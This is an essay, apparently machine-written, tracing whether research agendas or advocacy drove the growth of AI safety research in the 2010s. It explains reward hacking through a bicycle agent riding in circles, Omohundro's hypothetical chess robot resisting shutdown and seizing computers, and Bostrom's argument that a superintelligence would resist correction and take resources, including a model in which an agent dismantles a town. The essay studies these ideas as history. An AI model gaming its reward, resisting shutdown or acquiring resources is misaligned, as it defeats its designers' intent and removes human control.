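# Did tractable research problems cause the rise of AI safety research in the 2010s, or follow it?

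## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing unintended harm. During the 2010s the label covered both present-day failures, such as a speech recogniser that goes wrong on an unfamiliar accent, and what people in the field call AI risk, the possibility that a much more advanced system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In 2010 a handful of people worked on the subject, mostly outside universities. About ten years later, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), workshops and panels on AI safety were held regularly at the large AI conferences, although the field still had no conference of its own.

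That growth has two competing explanations. One is that researchers found concrete technical problems they could work on, and that this work made the danger credible. The other is that philosophers, famous advocates and donors drew attention to the danger first, and the technical problems came later. The answer matters to anyone who wants to start a research field, because the first explanation is a reason to write a good list of problems and the second is a reason to make the argument and raise the money.

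### Machine learning in brief

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves from data or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most systems in this history are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. To train one to recognise photographs, engineers show it a picture, compare its output with the right label, adjust all the values slightly to bring the output closer to that label, and repeat with the next picture. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. The writer Brian Christian, interviewed in Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), dates the deep-learning revolution to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from October 2012 with roughly 60 million connections.

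Every such system needs an objective function, a rule that scores how well it is doing. For a speech recogniser, the score might be the share of words it gets wrong.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error in an environment such as a maze, a video game or a road. Each action changes the situation the system faces next. A rule called the reward function gives the system points, which may arrive only after a long run of actions, and training favours whatever behaviour earns the most points in total. The designers have a behaviour in mind, but they write down the reward function rather than the behaviour itself.

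The gap between the two can be wide. Christian describes Danish researchers in the 1990s who trained a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. A reward for arrival alone would have taught it nothing until it got there by luck, so they added points for progress along the way. The program learned to ride in circles as fast as it could. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each metre gained earned one point and each metre lost cost nothing. A lap of a circle ten metres across would bring the bicycle ten metres closer and take it ten metres back, scoring 10 + 0 = 10 points, and the program could repeat the lap indefinitely. If the designers had deducted a point for each metre lost, the lap would have scored 10 − 10 = 0. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Christian compares the search for a hack-proof reward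 to whack-a-mole, since each repair tends to expose another loophole.

### Problems first or attention first

The problems-first explanation starts from the observation that machine-learning researchers judge a subject largely by whether they can run an experiment on it. Before 2016, the literature on AI risk mostly offered them arguments about machines that nobody could build, so even researchers who found the arguments persuasive had no experiments to run. Then *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five "practical research problems" in the language of objective functions and training. A doctoral student could pick one, try an idea on existing software and publish the results. Those publications made concern about AI risk respectable, which attracted more students.

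Christian states this view briefly when he says the paper showed that abstract worries about AI came down to problems that were "shovel-ready for the ML community". He remembers people getting perplexed looks at the 2016 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings, when they said they worked on safety. A year later, he recalls, there was a day-long safety workshop and nobody found it strange. This is good testimony that the mood changed. But Christian began full-time work on his book in the summer of 2016, so his recollection of the change starts at the same time as its proposed cause.

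On the attention-first explanation, the decisive events came before *Concrete Problems*, and a movement that already had convictions and money then gave people technical problems to work on. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had spent more than a decade arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, more than any other book, with moving the concern from "silly" to "serious". *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015) gives the view of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end "essentially everyone" present had signed an open letter calling for research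 on it. Within months of the book's publication, Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants, and nearly 300 applications came in. All this happened at least ten months before *Concrete Problems*.

Conn worked for the organisers, and signing a letter takes much less effort than a year of research. Still, later scholars with no stake in the conference give the same order of events. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and write that *Concrete Problems* "operationalized" the philosophers' concerns. Critics of the field tend to agree. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community, growing since the early 2000s, in which recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other and large donations support both. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts that description and stresses the overlapping funding networks. But the critics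 are mainly explaining the movement's current influence, and an account of how a community sustains itself is weaker evidence about what started it.

The blog post announcing the paper is consistent with both explanations. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, published on Google's research blog the week the paper was released, Olah (2016) wrote that AI safety risks had already "received a lot of public attention", and that most of the discussion so far had been hypothetical and speculative. Public attention therefore came before the agenda, and at least one of the people who wrote the agenda thought attention was not enough.

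### What rose, and when

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "rise", which covers four things that can move separately.

Public attention is the easiest to see. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a study of *New York Times* coverage, found that the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. Money means grants, donations and salaries for the work. Standing means that machine-learning researchers accept the subject as legitimate to work on, which they can do without believing in AI risk. Research output means papers and results. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found a significant increase in activity since 2015.

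In the summer of 2016, AI safety research had more attention and money, but its standing was still low. Newspapers were writing about loss of control, and Musk's grantees were at work. Yet after watching four White House symposia on AI, Conn (2016) reported in *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that researcher after researcher insisted on discussing only short-term issues and did not want to think about superintelligence. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Output can also grow without standing, as when a grant produces papers that the grantee's colleagues regard as eccentric. An explanation may therefore be right about one measure and wrong about another. The attention-first account looks most natural for money, and the problems-first account for standing.

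### What makes a problem tractable

A tractable problem is one on which a competent researcher can make checkable progress with the tools available at the time. Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems*, gave Conn an example from his own work on speech recognition. A system trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms performs very well on recordings like those but terribly on accented or noisy ones. Anyone with the recordings can measure the error rate on both sets, try a new training method and see whether the gap narrows.

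An important problem need not be tractable. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, point out that the proposal left many questions open, including how much agreement among people it would require, and that Yudkowsky intended it more as a design philosophy than a blueprint. The choice of values for a powerful machine may matter more than accents do, but no experiment of the time could have shown that one choice was better than another.

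A tractable problem isn't necessarily easy. No one has found a general solution to reward hacking since the bicycle agent learned to ride in circles, but researchers have been able to study it all that time because they can tell whether a given reward function fails.

A research agenda is a published list of problems with enough detail for others to start work on them. Tractable problems can exist for years without one. When Amodei looked for earlier work on the problems that worried him, he found a fair amount, but it was scattered across unrelated parts of the literature and often tied to one application. People also sometimes publish an agenda whose problems few readers know how to begin. *Concrete Problems* drew notice for combining an agenda with tractable problems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical" and said some were already turning up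 in Gym, the company's set of test environments for reinforcement learning.

The phrase "with the tools of the day" matters for the history because a problem can become tractable when the tools improve, even if its wording stays the same.

### What "caused" can mean

A factor can have started the rise only if it came first. It was necessary if the field would have stayed small without it, which can be true even of a factor that appeared after growth began, if that growth would otherwise have stopped. It sustained the rise if it kept people and money coming once growth was under way.

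Much of the apparent conflict between the two explanations disappears once we distinguish what started the growth from what sustained it. A book and a rich donor could have started it, and workable problems could have kept it from fading. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by the machine-learning professor David Krueger, offers a stronger rival to both explanations. Krueger says that the wider field took an interest in alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend) "because of the practical utility of alignment methods for large language models", the text-producing systems that spread after 2020, and not out of curiosity or fear of extinction. *AI in 2025*, a talk to an alignment workshop with over 300 attendees, likewise describes an explosion of interest since the months after the chatbot ChatGPT came out. Both claims concern what sustained the rise and made it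 large, so they can't explain why anyone was already doing the work in 2016.

### A possible common cause

Attention and tractable problems may also have grown together without either doing much to produce the other. Deep learning improved fast after 2012, and that progress could have produced both. It made talk of very capable machines sound less like science fiction, which brought attention and money. It also gave researchers powerful systems that failed in odd and measurable ways, which gave them tractable problems to study.

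People noticed the possibility at the time. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, suggested that *Superintelligence* had provoked a strong reaction perhaps because AI had recently made striking advances. The abstract of *Concrete Problems* opens by saying that rapid progress in machine learning has drawn growing attention to AI's effects on society. In a later history, Burden et al. say that the book and the deep-learning revolution together served as "a rallying cry for research talent and funding", and that deep learning also encouraged experimental work by showing what advanced AI might look like. Another, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), links the field's formal beginnings in the mid-2010s to the practical adoption of AI systems.

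Deep learning explains the timing of the rise better than its content. Yudkowsky founded his institute twelve years before AlexNet, so deep learning's success cannot explain the oldest part of the movement. And researchers faced with brittle speech recognisers could have built a field of machine-learning reliability that never mentioned extinction. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger describes the adoption of the label "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make work on extinction risk legitimate by broadening it to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. If Krueger is right, people already worried about AI risk deliberately helped connect the two subjects, and the common cause cannot be the full explanation.

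### Four tests

The simplest check is which came first. If research output was already climbing in 2015, a paper published in June 2016 did not start the climb. However, Juric and colleagues report an increase "since 2015", and most of that increase may have come in 2017 and 2018. Papers also appear months or years after their authors begin work, so a publication date comes well after the decision to study a problem.

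The people who made the decisions often gave their reasons. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the staff of what became Open Philanthropy, later the field's largest philanthropic funder, first looked into AI because the stakes seemed high and few philanthropists were paying attention. Amodei gave Conn more mixed reasons. He mentioned the brittle systems he had seen at Baidu and Google and the scattered literature. He also said that he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but wanted to stick to the kind of systems that people were actually building. His answer contains both explanations and the common cause. Stated reasons need some discounting, because if advocates chose the field's name to win over sceptical colleagues, they may have chosen their public reasons the same way.

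Cases where one factor was present without the other are more informative, because they come closest to an experiment. Researchers could already study reward hacking in the 1990s. Christian notes that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, did theoretical work in that decade on how to alter a reward without changing the best behaviour, but no field of AI safety formed around it. That counts against the idea that tractable problems are enough on their own, though computers were weak then and the failures did little harm. The reverse case is 2014 to mid-2016, when AI safety had plenty of attention but few machine-learning researchers had an agenda they could use. What did and did not grow in that period is some of the best evidence available.

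We can only judge what would probably have happened otherwise, but it helps to ask how replaceable each event was. Amodei recalled that he and his co-authors on *Concrete Problems* found they already shared a general outlook, which suggests that somebody would have written a similar list before long. Companies selling language models would have needed those models to follow instructions even if Bostrom had not written a book, but it is much less clear that they would have found people who had already spent years on the problem.

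### Dates from 2000 to 2023

The dates below come from the works already named and from *Timeline of AI safety*, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which lists letters, conferences and research centres.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Burden et al. |
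| October 2012 | AlexNet sets off the deep-learning revolution | Wiblin and Harris |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Quillette |
| 2–5 January 2015 | About 80 people meet in Puerto Rico; Musk announces $10 million for research | Conn |
| 1 July 2015 | The Future of Life Institute names 37 teams to share $7 million | Conn |
| 2015 | OpenAI starts up with support from Musk and Sam Altman | *Timeline of AI safety* |
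| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 21 June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears | OpenAI |
| August 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley | *Activism by the AI Community* |
| Late 2017 | NeurIPS hosts a day-long safety workshop | Wiblin and Harris |
| 2020 | Practical alignment research surges as large language models improve | *Diary of a Doomer* |
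| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public | *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2023 | AI researchers sign the Statement on AI Risk, which Krueger initiated | *Diary of a Doomer* |

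## 2000 to 2014: arguments, a book and public figures

Before 2014, arguments about AI risk and technical ideas for making machines safe came mostly from different people, and neither group started a research field.

The arguments came largely from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Its founder, Yudkowsky, had left high school to teach himself. His early excitement about AI turned to terror, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025). He knew Nick Bostrom through the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, people who hope technology will radically extend human lives and abilities. In 2005 the Singularity Institute began operating in Silicon Valley. The same year, Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the computing entrepreneur James Martin.

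People who built AI systems mostly ignored both institutes. Khatchadourian attributes this to the field's early disappointments. Programs that did well in the laboratory were useless in everyday situations, so researchers gave up on building a whole mind and worked on parts of it, such as vision or speech. Questions about what a whole mind might do came to seem silly to them, and outsiders took them over.

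### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the clearest early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). The paper argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm unless its designers take great care. It appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, and Omohundro had ten minutes to present it in Memphis that March.

The transcript of that presentation, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), centres on a hypothetical robot that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most successful chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, so a plan that prevents this scores higher than one that allows it. Extra computers would improve its play, so plans for obtaining them also score higher, even if they belong to someone else. If someone changed its goal to checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason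 to protect its current goal. Nobody needs to program these tendencies, which Omohundro called drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Real programs are rarely such single-minded maximisers, but Omohundro used economics to argue that advanced ones would become so. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. By a standard theorem, an agent whose choices fit no such function can lose resources for nothing. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100 (an invented figure), this person pays $300 to end up where they began. A system able to rewrite its own code would have reason to remove such loops, which would bring it closer to being a consistent maximiser.

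He admitted exceptions. For instance, a system might delete part of its utility function if storing that part took too many resources. He also described a case of reward hacking, in which the robot's goal is to maximize its internal count of games won, so it can raise the count without playing. His remedy was to state the goal in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world. This is correct but incomplete, because he gave no method for doing it.

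Omohundro had expected people to agree that this was a problem and start designing safe systems. Omohundro (2016) recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that audience members instead stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines like people, or that the argument applied only to creatures that had evolved. He is describing his own rejection, so grievance may have coloured his account. But he also calls the original paper widely read, so obscurity can't explain why so few researchers took it up. Eight years after it appeared, the technical follow-up he singled out for praise was one recent paper by two researchers, one who worked at MIRI and one who was affiliated with it.

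### A First Law for software

By contrast, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, had a method in 1994 but described no catastrophe. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), subtitled "a call to arms", takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Its examples are modest, such as a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

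The agent they had in mind was a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They gave it constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition such as "this file is either backed up on tape or still on the disk". Call the initial state W₀ and the state after the j-th action Wⱼ. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every file,

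if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.

A dont-disturb constraint forbids the agent from creating new violations but does not require it to repair old ones. Any set of these constraints is therefore consistent, since an agent that does nothing obeys them all. Ordinary rules can contradict each other, and no general procedure can always detect when they do.

Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If it finds a conflict it has four options:

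- It can note that the harmful effect was already true at the start, in which case the action changes nothing.
- It can arrange conditions so that the effect doesn't occur.
- It can make the effect harmless.
- It can refuse the action and look for another.

The first two options are unavailable for an unsaved document, so the agent must either back up the file before deleting it or leave it alone. The check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraints. A weaker constraint, restore, requires the agent to tidy up when it has finished, for example by compressing files it had to open. Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over restore.

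This was a tractable problem. Weld and Etzioni supplied definitions, an algorithm, an analysis of how much computation it needed and a long list of open questions. They also argued that safety mattered commercially, because society would reject autonomous agents that nobody could make safe. Yet no research field grew out of the paper, which was due to appear at the 1994 conference of AAAI, the main professional association for AI researchers. According to Khatchadourian, AAAI had still paid virtually no attention to the ethical and social implications of AI research by 2007.

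One reason may be that the method assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the initial state, that nothing else changed the world, and that every action had a predictable effect. Those assumptions are tolerable for a program managing files on a disk, but not for a robot in a kitchen. A rule against breaking crockery is also of little use to a robot that can't recognise a plate. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman recalls that researchers developed planning and reasoning methods as though someone would supply the system with its perceptions, when robots of the time couldn't really see or hear anything.

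Etzioni lost interest. He later told Khatchadourian that he had explored the deeper questions in a brief paper decades earlier and found them too remote to think about productively. If he meant this paper, he misremembered it, because he and Weld ended it by calling the question "increasingly pressing".

### The professional association takes a look

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He had known I. J. Good, the statistician who first described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Horvitz thought it worth asking whether the field could prepare for a bad outcome even if most of its members considered the idea crazy. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Etzioni and Andrew Ng. They worked in three groups, covering long-term concerns, shorter-term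 problems, and ethics and law, and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel's long-term group wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". It also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly before anyone estimated its likelihood.

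Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, summed up the general attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". The chairs noted that AI scientists were openly disappointed by how slowly the field was moving. The dissenters on the panel were less calm. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that he couldn't say he was 99 per cent certain of fifty years of safety.

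The panel counts against any theory that respectability alone explains the rise of AI safety research. Some of the most senior people in AI had said, under their association's name, that research on verifying the behaviour of machines would be valuable. Hardly anyone acted on it, although an open letter would make a similar request six years later. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running project back to the panel, but the project began only in 2014, when the general view of AI had changed.

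### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had been planning a book on threats to human survival, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing until he moved it to a separate file, which became *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that worked through Bostrom's book the month it was published, reduces the case for expecting a disaster to three theses. Bostrom had published two of them before the book.

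The orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In that sense, a highly intelligent system could have the sole aim of counting grains of sand or making paperclips. If the thesis is true, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will work out what is right and do it. This is compatible with the existence of moral facts, and even with the view that a fully rational being would act on them, because a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom allowed small exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold complicated goals, or an intelligent one that wants to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is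 possible. It doesn't imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy, and much of Bostrom's worry was that it would be hard.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis restates Omohundro's argument more cautiously. Some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent that wants something to happen in the future will usually do better if it still exists then, still has the same goal, and has more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. He also listed cases in which an agent might change its own goals, for example so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

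According to the first-mover thesis, the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over every other intelligence and be able to shape the future alone. This is more likely if the last stage of progress toward superintelligence is quick. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so machines might progress gradually for decades without alarming anyone, then pass through the whole range of human intelligence in a step or two.

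If all three hold, the first superintelligence may have a goal that has nothing to do with human welfare, it will have reasons to resist correction and collect resources, and nobody will be able to stop it. Humans could be in its way, because they use resources and might interfere. On this argument, catastrophe is a plausible default, which people could avoid by solving the control problem in time. The machine does not have to be malicious or conscious. The argument also does not depend on a date, and Bostrom wrote that he was not arguing that a breakthrough was near.

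### Little for a researcher to test

A machine-learning student who finished the book in the autumn of 2014 and wanted to help would have struggled to test its arguments. The student could have shown that a game-playing program will pursue whatever score its designers choose, but nobody doubted that of weak programs, and the orthogonality thesis matters only for very strong ones. To test instrumental convergence, the student could have built a program with an off switch to see whether it learned to protect itself, but the image classifiers and game players of the day had no general understanding of their own situation from which such a plan might arise. A negative result would have proved little, because Bostrom expected agents to recognise these instrumental reasons more reliably as they became more intelligent, and he therefore concentrated on a hypothetical agent far beyond human ability.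 The claim about a decisive advantage could be tested directly only if a system actually gained one.

A speech researcher could compare error rates on two sets of recordings, but readers of *Superintelligence* had no such measurements. Etzioni responded to the book with "Show me the evidence," as training in science encourages.

Mathematics was possible, and a few people tried it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, wrote that the arguments had been "purely philosophical" up to then. They modelled a universe made of separate regions, in which an agent chooses actions for each region using a shared pool of resources. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions:

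U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent is indifferent to a region if the corresponding term in its utility never changes, whatever happens there. Suppose that some course of action in that region returns everything it uses and yields something extra. With invented figures, dismantling a town might tie up 5 units of energy and give back 20. The agent loses nothing by doing this, because its utility doesn't depend on the town, and it gains if the extra 15 units let it do better elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that adding such an action never lowers the agent's total utility.

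The model clarified an argument with critics who thought a powerful AI would trade with people or leave them alone. In the model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from force. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that their theorems were not mathematically difficult, would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing, and held only insofar as such simple models apply to reality. The work gave theorists something to do but offered almost nothing to people who trained neural networks.

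### Scientists and billionaires speak up

Some of the public warnings came before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, raised the problem in 2013 on a panel at IJCAI, a major international AI conference. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. *Superintelligence* came out a few months later, so Russell and Hawking can't have been reacting to it, though Bostrom's earlier papers were available to them.

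Businessmen took up the subject afterwards. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October 2014 he said that "with AI, we are summoning the demon". Bill Gates also recommended the book and said during a talk in China that he couldn't understand people who saw no problem. Ough reports that Sam Altman, who had recently taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator and would soon help found OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

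None of these people announced an experimental result, because there was none to announce. The attention came through a book and famous names.

### Inside a deep-learning laboratory

Public attention didn't persuade researchers. David Krueger, later a machine-learning professor, was already worried that AI could cause human extinction when he joined one of the world's leading deep-learning groups, at the University of Montreal, as a master's student in 2013. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might look forward to machines replacing people, or might not have given the question much thought. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

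Krueger says discussion really began once newspapers and broadcasters took up Bostrom's book. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors and a pioneer of deep learning, thought people with such fears had read too much science fiction. He went on Radio Canada to play the concerns down and sent the interview to the group's mailing list, along with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In conversation around the same time, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Krueger remembers open mockery from nearly everyone he spoke to.

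This is one man's memory of a dispute in which he now feels vindicated, and he describes his opponents' arguments as poor. The message he sent at the time is better evidence. It said that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". Although he was the group's loudest alarmist, he tried to persuade his machine-learning colleagues partly by pointing them to the unsolved technical problem of how to build a shutdown button that an intelligent agent would have no incentive to disable.

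Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars dates from the same period. It is a better argument than its fame as an insult suggests. Ng claimed that the problem was too far off for present work to be useful, not that a superintelligent machine would be safe. The AAAI panel he had served on took much the same position in 2009. Answering him meant showing either that the machines were closer than he thought or that useful work could start at once.

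### Two polls and a quarrel

In 2016 Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by surveying researchers. He asked when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as outside the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few of them saw a threat. He published the results in an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

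Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey but was still worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about danger, and that his figures would have supported a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked about danger in his poll, and more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who answered it gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the overall effect of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic.

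Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey, but the poll they preferred was also weak. Müller and Bostrom ran that poll in 2012 and 2013 and give its details in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

| Group | Replies | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
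| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |

"More than half" of the most-cited authors therefore means at least 15 of the 100 whom Müller and Bostrom approached. Researchers who thought the question foolish may well have ignored the email. The largest group of replies came from conferences for people committed to building general AI, which the pollsters had hosted or organised, and that group gave catastrophe the highest probability. Still, the eminent technical researchers who replied gave catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's headline even after allowing for a large bias in who chose to answer.

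In his reply of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess statements about AI risk "based on data", though the data on both sides of this dispute were opinions. Five months after *Concrete Problems* came out, well-known researchers were still arguing in public over whether their colleagues took AI risk seriously.

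### Why the book succeeded where the papers had not

Bostrom's book contained little that was new. Khatchadourian describes its contribution as applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic thought. Omohundro had published the argument about self-protection and resources six years earlier and had met with shouting, so something besides the content must explain why the book was received differently.

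Bostrom attributed the earlier neglect to embarrassment. He told Khatchadourian that the topic had belonged to "cranks" and that academics didn't want to be mistaken for one. An Oxford professor with a careful manner gave them some protection. But Bostrom had been at Oxford since 2003 and published the orthogonality and convergence theses in a philosophy journal in 2012, and he remembered that period as "long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention". His 2014 book made much the same argument and got a very different response. Part of the difference is that a readable book with a fable about sparrows raising an owl reaches more people than a journal article, but that hardly explains why computer scientists began to reconsider.

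Russell brought a different kind of authority. He had co-written the field's main textbook, so nobody could call him ignorant of AI. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treats his own later book on the problem as "crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. His endorsement probably mattered most to people outside the field and in its older branches. It mattered less in Krueger's circle, where deep-learning researchers dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that their own methods were replacing. The pioneers they did respect, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, all played down the danger.

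The strongest candidate is the change in AI itself. Selman says in his slides that a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds about how fast the field was moving in the five years or so after 2009. His main reason is that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. He also lists deep learning, whose success hardly anyone had predicted, and unprecedented investment by companies such as Google. He doesn't mention a book or a philosophical argument. Khatchadourian reports that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

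This kind of progress undermined the best reason for ignoring Omohundro, which was that the machines he described were centuries away. It also influenced Bostrom. According to Ough, the Future of Humanity Institute concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years, then moved towards AI in the early 2010s as machine learning advanced.

But progress alone didn't make people think about the danger. The Montreal group knew about the advances of 2012 as early as anyone, yet Krueger found in 2013 that his colleagues hadn't considered where they might lead. They started discussing it when the book's publicity forced them to. Most likely, deep learning made the old argument harder to dismiss, while Bostrom, Russell and their famous readers brought it to people's attention. Without AlexNet and its successors, *Superintelligence* might have been received the way Omohundro's paper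 was. Researchers would probably have left the consequences of their work to science fiction writers for some time longer if the book hadn't been published.

### Did the attention backfire?

Publicity can also harden opposition, and some evidence suggests that it did. Khatchadourian found that researchers were reluctant to take a middle position in public, partly because the book had helped to polarise the debate. Headlines were about either doom or a reprieve from it. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and the technologist Jaron Lanier compared the believers to a religion. Deep learning had only just emerged from decades of neglect, and its leaders did not much want to hear that their success might be a catastrophe.

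Hostility to the subject was older than the book, so it doesn't rule out the view that attention raised the field's standing, which is a separate question from its funding. Selman recalls that the 2009 panel already found the warnings from outside AI "too alarmist", and audiences were shouting at Omohundro when almost nobody had heard of the subject. After 2014, researchers began to feel obliged to respond. Krueger, who has more reason than most to resent the mockery, thinks that they engaged with the topic only because they had to defend themselves in public, and that this led to valuable discussions. Bengio moved fairly quickly from calling the worry nonsense to saying that it was valid and that a few people should probably study it, although more pressing problems came first.

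That concession gave the subject a little standing but no programme of work. Selman's slides likewise report "no consensus on what should be done" among researchers who had come to see human-level AI as approaching. He doubted that the field could restrict the underlying technologies, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy. He thought safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable bounds were more promising, perhaps through provable constraints or a separate program that monitors the first. Weld and Etzioni had asked for something very similar in 1994, but people were now willing to fund it.

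## 2015: a conference, an open letter and the first large grants

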